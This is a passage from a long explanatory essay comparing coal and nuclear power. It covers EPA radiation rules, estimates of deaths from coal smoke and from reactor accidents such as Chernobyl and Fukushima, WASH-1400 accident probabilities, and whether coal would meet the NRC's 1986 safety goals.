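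These sums don't match mines to reactors exactly, because American reactors also used imported uranium, and the coal figure leaves out coal mining. Still, the ranking depends on what is counted, as it did in the studies of individual plants. The 1989 figures give no good reason to think that the EPA left the more dangerous source of radiation without a limit.

### The deaths left out of the calculation

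A much larger flaw in the figure of $22 billion per death is that it assigns the whole cost of the filters to the radioactivity they catch, when nearly everything they catch is ordinary ash. The EPA acknowledged in a note under its cost table that a retrofit "would yield additional health benefits due to reductions in particulate emissions". It had gone further in the March proposal, where it said it had earlier declined to regulate coal's radioactivity partly because other pollutants from the same boilers "cause far more risk". It didn't estimate the health benefits of reducing those other pollutants in either document.

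A rough calculation shows how much could depend on them. Suppose that a regulator would pay $5 million to prevent a death, which is about the NRC's $2 million after inflation. The utility retrofit would then be worth $4.4 billion a year if it prevented 880 deaths. There were about 240 million Americans, of whom about 2.16 million died each year at a death rate of 9 per 1,000. With the same assumption as before, that death rates rise by 6 percent for each 10 micrograms of fine particles, the necessary improvement in the air is small:

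2,160,000 × 0.06 × (0.07 ÷ 10) ≈ 900 deaths a year

The retrofit's benefits would have covered its cost if it had lowered the average American's exposure by about 0.07 micrograms per cubic metre. Ordinary city air at the time contained well over 10 micrograms per cubic metre.

It is uncertain whether precipitators would have achieved this, because they catch ash but not sulphur dioxide and work least well on the smallest particles. The retrofit might have failed a full cost-benefit test, but the agency should have based its decision on that test instead of comparing the cost with 0.2 cancers.

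The EPA had some excuse, because the large studies that tied fine particles to deaths in ordinary American cities did not begin to appear until 1993. The Clean Air Act also covered hazardous pollutants such as radionuclides in one section and ordinary particles in others, so officials working on radionuclides could reasonably think that their colleagues were responsible for smoke.

The EPA was less reasonable when some commenters asked it to consider the combined effect of the radioactive and other pollutants that a source emits. It replied that it could not quantify such effects, but that they "would not substantially alter" its conclusions if it could. For coal boilers, this is hard to reconcile with the EPA's own remark that the other pollutants caused far more risk than the radioactive ones.

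Commenting for the NRDC on the 1983 proposal, Doniger, Finamore and Cochran (1983) had already objected, in *Comments on the Proposed National Hazardous Air Pollutant Emissions Standards for Radionuclides*, to judging coal's radionuclides alone. They wanted the agency to count the total risk from radionuclides and "the dozens of other known and suspected toxic trace contaminants" in the same smoke. A filter removes all of these together, so a regulator that weighs its cost against each pollutant separately may reject it even when the total benefit is well worth the cost.

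The objection is sound, and the NRDC could have made it stronger. Doniger and his colleagues were thinking of toxic substances carried on the ash, but the particles themselves probably do most of the harm. They also complained that the EPA had looked only at average coal plants when many might be more dangerous. The agency partly met this complaint in 1989 by calculating individual risk from the boilers with the largest emissions, but it never addressed the point about total risk.

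The NRDC's remedy is harder to defend. Doniger and colleagues argued that the Clean Air Act did not allow the EPA to weigh costs against benefits when it set these limits. They wanted the EPA to make every significant source match the best controls already in use or readily available, and to require new technology if the most exposed person's added risk was still above 1 in a million. They accepted that some plants might have to close. This policy would have led to something like the retrofit at coal plants, which may well have been worthwhile because it would also have reduced smoke. But it would have meant spending a lot on the fuel cycle to prevent a small fraction of a death a year, with no comparable benefit from cleaner air.

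A comment from the nuclear side made a similar complaint, warning that a shift from nuclear power to more polluting technologies would do far more harm than the rule could prevent. The EPA answered that weighing those costs and benefits was "outside the purview of the Agency". The EPA therefore ignored deaths from smoke both when it considered cleaning up coal and when it considered the side effects of regulating nuclear power.

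### How reactors returned to the NRC's rules

The 10 mrem limit on reactors did not last. The EPA suspended it for three months on the day of publication, because the NRC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had objected that it duplicated the NRC's own rules. The NRC doubted that a second set of rules would make anyone safer, and the NIH feared that it would discourage the use of radioactive materials in medicine. The EPA had little evidence against these objections. In 1985 it had said that emissions from NRC licensees were already low enough to protect the public with an ample margin of safety, and it issued the 1989 limit mainly to meet a court deadline.

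In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress allowed the EPA to let the NRC regulate its own licensees' radioactive emissions if the EPA found that the NRC's rules provided an ample margin of safety. Congress also told the EPA to study toxic emissions from power-plant boilers before deciding whether to regulate them, which delayed any decision on coal. The EPA extended the suspension for power reactors and withdrew the suspended limit in September 1995. Reactors were still subject to the 25 mrem limit and the NRC's stricter design guides, while coal boilers still had no radiation limit.

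## How many people has each source of electricity killed?

Coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear power has. In the United States alone, it killed about 460,000 people aged 65 and over between 1999 and 2020, according to the best estimate. Reactor accidents have caused about 60 confirmed radiation deaths worldwide. The evacuation around Fukushima killed roughly 2,300 more people, and projections of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl range from 4,000 to 40,000 or higher. The EPA's 1989 comparison included none of these deaths because it covered only cancers from routine releases of radioactivity.

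### Deaths from American coal smoke

The figure of 460,000 comes from *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023). Henneman and colleagues measured the risk from coal's particles separately, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that they were as harmful as any other PM2.5. To estimate the yearly level of "coal PM2.5" in each postal code, they modelled how the wind carried sulphur dioxide from 480 coal plants and how much of it turned into particles. They then compared those levels with records of 32.5 million deaths between 1999 and 2016 from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65, and adjusted for other risks such as low income.

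Death rates rose by about 1.25 percent for each extra microgram of coal PM2.5 per cubic metre. (The article also gives 1.12 percent, but that doesn't match its relative risk of 1.0125.) For PM2.5 in general, the increase among Medicare patients is 0.6 percent, the rate used in the earlier example of smoke deaths. Coal's particles therefore appear to be about twice as deadly as average PM2.5.

A short calculation roughly reproduces the toll for 1999. About 1.75 million people on Medicare died in an average year, and the average level of coal PM2.5 in 1999 was 2.34 micrograms:

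1,750,000 × 0.0125 × 2.34 ≈ 51,000 deaths a year

*Coal power plant pollution contributes to more deaths than scientists realized* (Henneman, 2023) reports 55,000 deaths. The true number is probably higher because more people live in the more polluted postal codes.

By 2020, the average level had fallen to 0.07 micrograms and the annual toll to 1,600. About 390,000 of the 460,000 deaths came in the nine years from 1999 to 2007. After that, many owners fitted scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke, and others closed their plants as regulation tightened and gas became cheaper. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, scrubbers installed in 2009 and 2010 cut the estimated toll from 640 deaths a year to 80.

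### How firm the coal estimate is

The published range of 420,000 to 500,000 covers only statistical error in the main model. Henneman and colleagues also tried other methods, which changed the total by much more than this range.

| Method | Deaths, 1999–2020 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 460,000 |
| Ordinary PM2.5 risk, from an older study of the general population | 200,000 |
| Ordinary PM2.5 risk, from Medicare patients | 240,000 |
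| Wind model without conversion to particle levels | 650,000 |
| Exposure adjusted to match measured sulphate | 790,000 |

The highest figure comes from a comparison with rural air monitors, which suggested that the wind model underestimated exposure and overestimated how fast it fell. The 1,600 deaths for 2020 may therefore be too low. However, a more detailed model of atmospheric chemistry gave 20,000 deaths for 2006, compared with 35,000 from the main method.

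It is also possible that something other than smoke caused some of these deaths. As *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* points out, wealthy people tend to be healthier and can afford to move to places with clean air. Henneman and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain away their result if it were associated with both coal particles and death rates at a relative risk of 1.125, which is a weak association. Their better evidence is that death rates fell more in the postal codes where coal particles fell more, which permanent differences between places can't explain.

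It is more certain that coal has killed a large number of people than that its particles are unusually toxic. In Scientific American's *Coal Power Kills a 'Staggering' Number of Americans*, George Thurston, who has studied coal particles for decades, said the result agreed with his own research. But other researchers have found little sign that particles from coal or sulphur are more harmful than other particles. Even if they are only as harmful as average, the toll is 200,000 or more.

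Some earlier estimates were lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Coal pollution fatalities* gave about 10,000 deaths a year, roughly half of what the more detailed chemistry model gave for 2006. The figure was based on a National Academies estimate that power plants did $62 billion of damage in 2005 and a value of $6 million per death. A follow-up, IEEE Spectrum's *A Note on Coal Pollution Fatalities*, acknowledged that the 10,000 figure did not appear in the Academies' report.

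### Nuclear power without a major accident

Most deaths from routinely operating nuclear power are among workers. *Health Effects Attributable to Coal and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Alternatives* (Gotchy, 1977), a draft report for the NRC, estimated 0.47 deaths per year from running a 1,000-megawatt plant and supplying its fuel. Workers accounted for 0.36 of these, including 0.2 from accidents in uranium mines. The report attributed 0.06 deaths among the public to routine radiation, about three times what UNSCEAR's more recent dose estimate implies.

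Radon in badly ventilated mines gave thousands of early uranium miners lung cancer, especially in East Germany and the American Southwest. Much of the uranium they mined went into weapons, so it's hard to say how many of their deaths to attribute to electricity.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hardly changes the total. Nobody died at the time, and the roughly two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose of about 1 mrem. Most official estimates of the total dose to the population were between 2,000 and 3,300 person-rem, which under LNT means one or two eventual cancer deaths.

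### Chernobyl

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is the only reactor accident known to have killed members of the public through radiation. Two people died immediately, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. Of the 600 workers on site that morning, 134 developed acute radiation sickness and 28 of them died within three months, according to the UNSCEAR findings in the World Health Organization's *FAQs Chernobyl* (2011).

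Radioactive iodine also caused thyroid cancer, mainly in people who drank contaminated milk as children. The UN Information Service reported that this is the only radiation effect UNSCEAR has found in the general public. Several thousand people have had the disease, but it is usually curable and few have died. Radiation probably didn't cause every case. *Thyroid Cancer after Chornobyl*, from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, describes a study of all Ukraine's districts in which radiation explained only part of the difference in thyroid cancer rates between them.

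All the larger figures are projections, and they differ mainly in which people they include. The best-known figure is 4,000 deaths, from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies. Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health* breaks this down into 47 emergency workers who had already died (some of them from other causes), nine children who had died of thyroid cancer, and 3,940 projected cancer deaths. The projection covers only the 586,000 most exposed people: 200,000 emergency and recovery workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas.

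In 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated up to 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. This estimate also covers several million people in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), from the WHO's cancer research agency, IARC, covers all of Europe and gives a range of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths, with a central estimate of 16,000 by 2065.

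Anyone can check the European figure by multiplying the population dose by the risk per unit of dose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* uses UNSCEAR's estimates of lifetime dose, which are 15.6 million person-rem in the former Soviet Union and 16.3 million in the rest of Europe. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem:

31.9 million × 0.0005 ≈ 16,000 deaths

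The figure of 40,000 comes from the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie. WISE International's *TORCH other Chernobyl report* summarises his report for an anti-nuclear readership. Fairlie assumed a somewhat larger dose, 40 million person-rem, and twice the usual risk per unit of dose. With the usual risk, that dose would give 20,000 deaths. An early dose estimate about twice as high as the current one led to projections of up to 60,000 deaths.

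About half of the 16,000 deaths would be among some 500 million people outside the former Soviet Union, who received an average of about 33 mrem each over their lifetimes, no more than a few weeks of natural background radiation. Nobody will ever be able to confirm these deaths or rule them out, because Europe will have several hundred million cancers from other causes over the same period. The 4,000 figure also depends on a model, but it covers only people who received much larger doses. Because it leaves out everyone else, it is too low as a total, and 16,000 is the better estimate for anyone who accepts LNT.

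### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people, but the plant's radiation killed nobody at the time. In 2018 the Japanese government attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. Projections of eventual cancer deaths under LNT range from about a hundred to a thousand or more.

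The evacuation was more harmful than the radiation. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the prefecture has recorded about 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths. Most of the dead were elderly people who had lost medical care or been moved repeatedly between shelters. Some would have died anyway, because the earthquake and tsunami had also driven people from their homes. A full comparison should include most of these deaths even though radiation didn't cause them, because a coal plant would never have required the evacuation.

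### Deaths per unit of electricity

As with the EPA's figures, the fair comparison is deaths per terawatt-hour. For many years the standard source was a 2007 article in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. They used results from a European Union research project that modelled smoke from European power plants and applied the usual risk for particles. Their estimate for coal was 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, and they thought the true number could be as low as a quarter of that or as high as four times that.

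Their figure for nuclear power was 0.07, with about a quarter from accidents at work, most of the rest from routine radiation, and almost nothing from large accidents. The website Our World in Data later kept their coal figure but replaced the nuclear one with 0.03, based mainly on the 2,300 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation and a few hundred from Chernobyl. The popular claim that coal is about 800 times as deadly as nuclear power therefore rests on a coal figure for European plants around 2000 and a nuclear figure that leaves out most projected cancers.

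American coal plants generated about 36,300 terawatt-hours from 1999 to 2020, and reactors worldwide have generated roughly 100,000 since the 1950s. The last three rows of the table add the 2,300 Fukushima deaths to each projection for Chernobyl, divide by the reactors' output, and then add Markandya and Wilkinson's 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour for everything else.

| Electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Basis |
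|---|---|---|
| Coal, United States, 1999 | 29 | Henneman |
| Coal, United States, 1999–2020 | 13 | Henneman and colleagues |
| Coal, United States, 2020 | 2 | Henneman and colleagues |
| Coal, Europe, around 2000 | 25 | Markandya and Wilkinson |
| Nuclear, world, 4,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.13 | Chernobyl Forum |
| Nuclear, world, 16,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.25 | IARC |
| Nuclear, world, 40,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.49 | Fairlie |

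Coal is about 50 times as deadly as nuclear power, using the American average for coal and the middle projection for Chernobyl. The ratio falls to about 4 with American coal in 2020 and the highest of the three Chernobyl projections. The year matters more than any other choice in the table. American coal was about 14 times as deadly in 1999 as in 2020, and scrubbers and cleaner fuel account for most of the decline. The country matters too. Markandya and Wilkinson cited an estimate of 77 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal plants in China.

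That low ratio is unfair to nuclear power in two ways. The American coal figures count only deaths from smoke among people over 65, so they leave out younger people, miners and train accidents. And the nuclear rate includes deaths from Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor that had no containment building and that no American company could have licensed. Without Chernobyl and Fukushima, the nuclear rate is about 0.07, and American coal from 1999 to 2020 was about 180 times as deadly.

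The linear no-threshold model (LNT) affects the ratio less than one might expect. If small doses do no harm, Chernobyl's toll falls to about 60 and routine radiation kills almost nobody, but the deaths from evacuation and workplace accidents remain. The nuclear rate would then be between 0.04 and 0.05, and coal would be nearly 300 times as deadly as nuclear, instead of 50 times.

The coal figures also assume that there is no safe dose, since Henneman and colleagues count deaths relative to air with no coal particles. That assumption is safer to make for smoke than for radiation, as Hamilton and Manne pointed out in 1978 in *Health and Economic Costs of Alternative Energy Sources*.

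None of these rates measures how many years of life each person lost. Sagan and Afifi (1978), in *The Biological Basis for Standard Setting for Environmental Pollutants*, warned that the statistics on smoke did not separate deaths early in life from slightly hastened deaths among people already very ill. A miner killed in a rockfall probably loses more years than the average victim of smoke. But counting years lost instead of deaths could hardly close a fiftyfold gap, particularly as many of the nuclear deaths are cancers in old age or deaths among elderly evacuees.

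### What regulators knew in the 1970s

The NRC began formally comparing deaths from coal and nuclear power only after a ruling required it to. Its environmental reviews of proposed reactors had compared the two mainly on cost and on land and water use. In January 1977, an NRC appeal board considering the proposed Hartsville reactors in Tennessee objected that the staff had described the health effects of emissions from the reactors but not from a coal plant. The staff prepared testimony in response, and Gotchy's draft report developed from that testimony.

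The table compares its results with two other assessments from the time, all converted to deaths per terawatt-hour. For Sagan and Afifi, the conversion assumes that a plant produces 7 terawatt-hours a year.

| Assessment | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gotchy, 1977 | 2–17 | 0.07 |
| Hamilton and Manne, 1978 | 1–20 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Sagan and Afifi, 1978 | 0.3–17 | 0.02–0.14 |

In every row, the lowest figure for coal is higher than the highest for nuclear. But the three rows are not independent, because all relied on work by Leonard Hamilton's group at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Gotchy thought the coal estimates were uncertain by as much as a factor of 100 and the nuclear estimates by a factor of about 10, which would allow some overlap.

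Gotchy's figure for coal trains was much more certain because it came from accident statistics. Trains carrying coal to a single large plant killed about 1.2 people a year, mostly at level crossings. That was more than twice his estimate of deaths from the entire nuclear fuel cycle.

The coal estimates varied so much because nobody knew which pollutant did the damage or how much of it was harmful. Researchers looked for correlations between air pollution and death rates across cities or neighbourhoods, but they had few measurements and could not follow individuals. Sagan and Afifi showed that two of the resulting formulas, applied to the same coal plant, gave 29 and 0.1 extra deaths a year among men aged 50 to 69. Hamilton and Manne's figures for a plant burning high-sulphur coal near 3 million people ranged from 0 to 450. A $22 million EPA study of air pollution and health in six cities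 had not resolved the uncertainty.

Even the upper estimates for coal may have been too low. Gotchy, like Hamilton and Manne, counted smoke deaths only within 80 kilometres of a plant, although sulphur particles can travel hundreds of kilometres. Hamilton and Manne estimated that coal power caused 1,900 to 15,000 deaths nationally in 1975, or at most 18 per terawatt-hour. Henneman and colleagues found a rate of 22 per terawatt-hour for 1999 to 2007, after two decades of improvement in pollution controls. If they had used the ordinary risk for PM2.5, the rate would have been about 10, still in the upper half of the 1970s range.

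The forecasts of deaths from reactor accidents were too low for the world's reactors as a whole. Hamilton and Manne expected 0.02 deaths from accidents per gigawatt-year, or about 0.002 per terawatt-hour. Chernobyl alone, at 16,000 deaths, comes to 0.16 per terawatt-hour, roughly 70 times as much. The forecast was for American reactors, which have done far better, but Chernobyl shows how much one accident can change the average. Gotchy had considered an error of this kind and wrote that accident risks twenty times higher would raise the nuclear total from 0.47 deaths per plant-year to 0.87. By his own figures the total would be about 1.2, still far below his lowest estimate for coal, 15.

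These assessments came too late for the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the NRC's 1975 design guides, though Brookhaven had published a preliminary version in 1974. The assessments had been public for more than a decade when the EPA decided in 1989 to set no radiation limit for coal boilers. By then, regulators had good reason to believe coal was the more dangerous fuel, but they could not have said confidently whether a coal plant killed two people a year or a hundred.

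## How unlikely must a reactor accident be, and would coal pass the same test?

The NRC's goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer, or about 2 deaths a year per million people. It also wants the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. American coal smoke would have failed the cancer test. On the fairest comparison, its death toll was about 34 times the limit on average from 1999 to 2020, and more than twice the limit in 2020.

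### Calculating the chance of an accident

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to measure their frequency directly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do this for American plants. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of the agency's advisers wondered whether the agency dared to attempt it. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number.

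Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts, power cuts and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

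Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Either of two emergency pumps can keep the core cool, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the chance of core damage is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million a year

Suppose both pumps get their power through the same switch, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The pumps then fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and core damage is 11 times as likely. An analyst who overlooks the switch will calculate far too low a risk, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

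WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most melts would do little harm outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. For someone living near a reactor, the estimated chance of being killed by an accident there was 1 in 5 billion a year. The summary concluded that dam failures, plane crashes, earthquakes and other disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people.

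That comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. The summary explained in a footnote that no figures existed for delayed deaths from the other disasters. But delayed cancers make up most of the expected harm from a reactor accident. Chernobyl killed about 30 people soon after the accident, and the middle projection of its eventual cancer deaths is 16,000.

### The Lewis committee

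Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues approved of the general method but not of how Rasmussen's team had used and presented it. According to the NRC's history of the episode, they called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of the summary. They also found the peer review inadequate.

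In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to believe that Rasmussen had either overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that he had "greatly understated the uncertainty". WASH-1400 gave its probabilities a margin of a factor of five in either direction. The power industry's research institute was more confident in the results. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that they were too optimistic by a factor of less than four at worst, and were probably too pessimistic.

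The NRC accepted the group's findings in January 1979 in its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study*. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, according to the statement as quoted by WISE International. Agency staff largely stopped using such methods. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident revived interest in the study's method because WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of core melts.

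### Later estimates and the operating record

The NRC updated the work with a study of five plants, *Severe Accident Risks*, and this time appointed a special committee to review the draft. For the two plants Rasmussen's team had analysed, the study put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 25,000 a year at Surry, in Virginia, and about 1 in 200,000 a year at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. These figures leave out fires and earthquakes. Designers of newer reactors aim for less than 1 in 100,000 a year.

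The actual accident rate worldwide has been higher than these numbers. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima's three meltdowns count as one event or three. That is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor per year. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4 percent.

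But one of those accidents was at Chernobyl, which had a kind of reactor that WASH-1400 did not cover. American power companies have had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time was 22 percent, so the American record is compatible with his estimate. It is also compatible with a rate several times higher or lower, which supports Lewis's point about uncertainty.

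Fukushima illustrates the problem with the two pumps. The earthquake cut off power from the grid, and a single tsunami then flooded the back-up generators of several reactors. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains that the models assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the event that starts an accident is independent of the condition of the safety systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also argued that the models assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than experience shows.

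Some researchers work from the history of accidents instead of fault trees. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies based only on the official severity scale. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* uses a smaller set of 99 incidents and concludes that standard methods underestimate the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. This is a serious criticism of those methods as a guide to financial risk, but it doesn't show that they underestimate deaths by the same factor. The costs include damaged equipment and lost production, so an accident such as Three Mile Island can cost over $1 billion and kill almost nobody.

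### The 1986 safety goals

In its first years, the NRC did not state how much accident risk it would accept. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told it to explain its safety objectives, and in 1980 its expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, drafted numerical safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes this draft and the revisions that followed.

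The committee based one of its proposed limits on coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 1 to 20 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, and it proposed the bottom of that range as the limit for a nuclear plant: 1 delayed cancer death per terawatt-hour, with a goal of less than 0.2. Nuclear power worldwide has caused about 0.25 deaths per terawatt-hour from all causes, counting 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl, which is well within the limit and close to the goal. American coal caused about 13 deaths per terawatt-hour from 1999 to 2020.

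The commissioners did not adopt that limit. Their final policy statement, published in August 1986, has two general goals. The first is that people near a plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The second is that the risks to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than those of "viable competing technologies" for making electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. The advisory committee had split over whether to require lower risks than those of the competing technologies.

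Two numerical objectives show whether a plant meets these goals:

| Objective | Limit | Comparison risk | Limit per person per year | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from reactor accidents | 0.1% | All other fatal accidents | 5 in 10 million | People within 1 mile |
| Cancer deaths from plant operation | 0.1% | Cancer from all other causes | 2 in a million | People within 10 miles |

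About 2 in every 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the 0.1 percent objective allows a plant to add 2 cancer deaths per million people a year. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that risk corresponds to a dose of 4 mrem a year, close to the 5 mrem design guide for routine releases to air. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant, the objective allows it to cause 0.2 cancer deaths a year, or 8 over 40 years. The commissioners said that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. They wanted a number low enough that living near a reactor would be no special concern.

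Both objectives limit the risk to the average individual near the plant, regardless of how many people are exposed, so a reactor beside a city could meet them as easily as one in a desert. Earlier drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Reducing the radius to 10 miles made the objective stricter, because doses are higher close to the plant, but it also excluded the small doses to distant populations that account for many of Chernobyl's projected deaths. The goal of being no more dangerous than competing technologies therefore never had its own numerical test.

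The objectives also leave out sabotage, the fuel cycle, contaminated land and the harm from an evacuation like Fukushima's. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how serious land contamination could be. The commissioners reconsidered the question after Fukushima and decided to deal with economic damage through cost-benefit analysis instead of a new goal.

### Core damage, large releases and legal force

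Estimating cancer deaths around a particular plant requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and much else, so the NRC mostly uses two simpler targets. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. With about 95 American reactors, that would allow roughly one such accident a century. A large early release, in which a large amount of radioactivity escapes before the people nearby can leave, should occur less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A reactor that just meets the core-damage target will meet the release target if its containment prevents a large early release in 9 out of 10 core-damage accidents.

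At the release target of 1 in 100,000 years, the average neighbour within a mile could have a 5 percent chance of dying in each release, and the yearly risk would still meet the early-death objective of 5 in 10 million. The 1986 statement proposed a tougher guideline of 1 large release in a million years. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

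None of these numbers is a legal limit. Travers, the NRC's chief staff official, told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation". The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the agency presumes that a plant provides this if it complies with the detailed rules on design and operation. In 1990 the commissioners told staff to use the goals to judge whether the rules as a whole were good enough, not to decide individual licences.

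The goals matter most when the NRC wants to order changes at an existing plant. If a change goes beyond adequate protection, the agency must show that it would make the plant substantially safer and be worth the cost. Staff use the core-damage target to screen such proposals, so the goals can protect a plant's owner from further demands as well as its neighbours from harm. The plants the NRC had reviewed by 1990 did better than the health objectives. The commissioners said this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations".

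The policy statement has not changed since 1986, but the rules around it are changing. The final rule for advanced reactors, issued in March 2026, altered an earlier proposal on health objectives (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*). In September 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reported on a wider proposal to remove outdated requirements for existing and new reactors and rely more on estimates of risk.

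### Applying the cancer objective to coal

Coal smoke kills mainly through heart and lung disease, so coal fails the test if its smoke adds more than 2 deaths a year per million people from any cause. The best figure to use is Henneman and colleagues' estimate of 460,000 deaths among Medicare patients from 1999 to 2020.

The obvious method is to divide the deaths by the 650 million person-years in the study. Those person-years run only to 2016, however. Coal killed relatively few people in the next four years, probably about 10,000, so the matching number of deaths is about 450,000:

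450,000 ÷ 650 million ≈ 700 deaths per million people a year

That is 350 times the objective. Applying the 0.1 percent directly instead gives only 12 times the objective, because coal accounted for 1.2 percent of the 38.6 million deaths in the Medicare population from 1999 to 2020.

The two results differ mainly because older people have a much higher death rate. The objective of 2 in a million is 0.1 percent of the cancer death rate among Americans of all ages, which is about 0.2 percent a year. About 5 percent of the Medicare population dies each year from all causes, 25 times the cancer rate. Measured against 0.1 percent of the Medicare rate, the multiple of 350 falls to 14, or to 12 when the cleaner years from 2017 to 2020 are included.

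Both methods are unfair. Dividing by Medicare person-years compares a death rate among older people with a limit derived from the whole population. Using coal's share of deaths compares it with every cause of death, whereas the NRC's objective compares reactors only with cancer. A better method is to spread the deaths over Americans of all ages, who numbered about 306 million on average:

460,000 ÷ (22 years × 306 million) ≈ 68 deaths per million people a year

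This is 34 times the objective, and it assumes that coal smoke killed nobody under 65.

| Method | 1999–2020 | 2020 only |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per person in Medicare, against 2 in a million | 350 times (to 2016) | About 20 times |
| Share of all Medicare deaths, against 0.1% | 12 times | About equal |
| Deaths per American of any age, against 2 in a million | 34 times | 2.4 times |

In 2020, coal killed about 1,600 older Americans, which was 2.4 times the limit, or a little over the limit if coal particles are only as harmful as other fine particles. The same assumption lowers the early 2000s figure from 34 times the limit to about 18. Coal was therefore close to the limit in 2020, but in the early 2000s it was far above it on any reasonable assumption.

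The comparison is still uneven, because the NRC applies its objective to people near one plant, whereas these figures combine the smoke from 480 plants. In the earlier example, a single coal plant added 0.1 micrograms of particles to the air of 3.5 million people and killed 19 of them a year. That is about 5 per million, or nearly three times the objective. The plant would pass if it added less than about 0.04 micrograms. Some well-filtered plants would probably meet the objective for most people living nearby, even if coal as a whole failed.

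Coal's radioactivity would easily pass the same test. In 1989 the EPA estimated that the most exposed person faced a lifetime risk of 2.5 in 100,000. That is about 0.4 in a million a year, or a fifth of the objective.

The goal that compares nuclear power with its competitors is easy to meet against coal but harder to meet against wind and solar. Our World in Data puts both at a few hundredths of a death per terawatt-hour, about the same as nuclear. Such a goal becomes stricter as competing technologies become safer. The EPA never had a similar goal for coal.

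### Did coal have an accident standard?

Coal has large accidents too, mostly in mines and at the dams that hold back its waste. In 1968 an explosion in a mine at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress responded with a law that set limits on methane and required better ventilation. In 1972 a coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, in the same state, collapsed and killed 125 people. Federal rules on waste dams at mines followed in the 1970s, but neither the law nor the rules set a maximum probability for a disaster.

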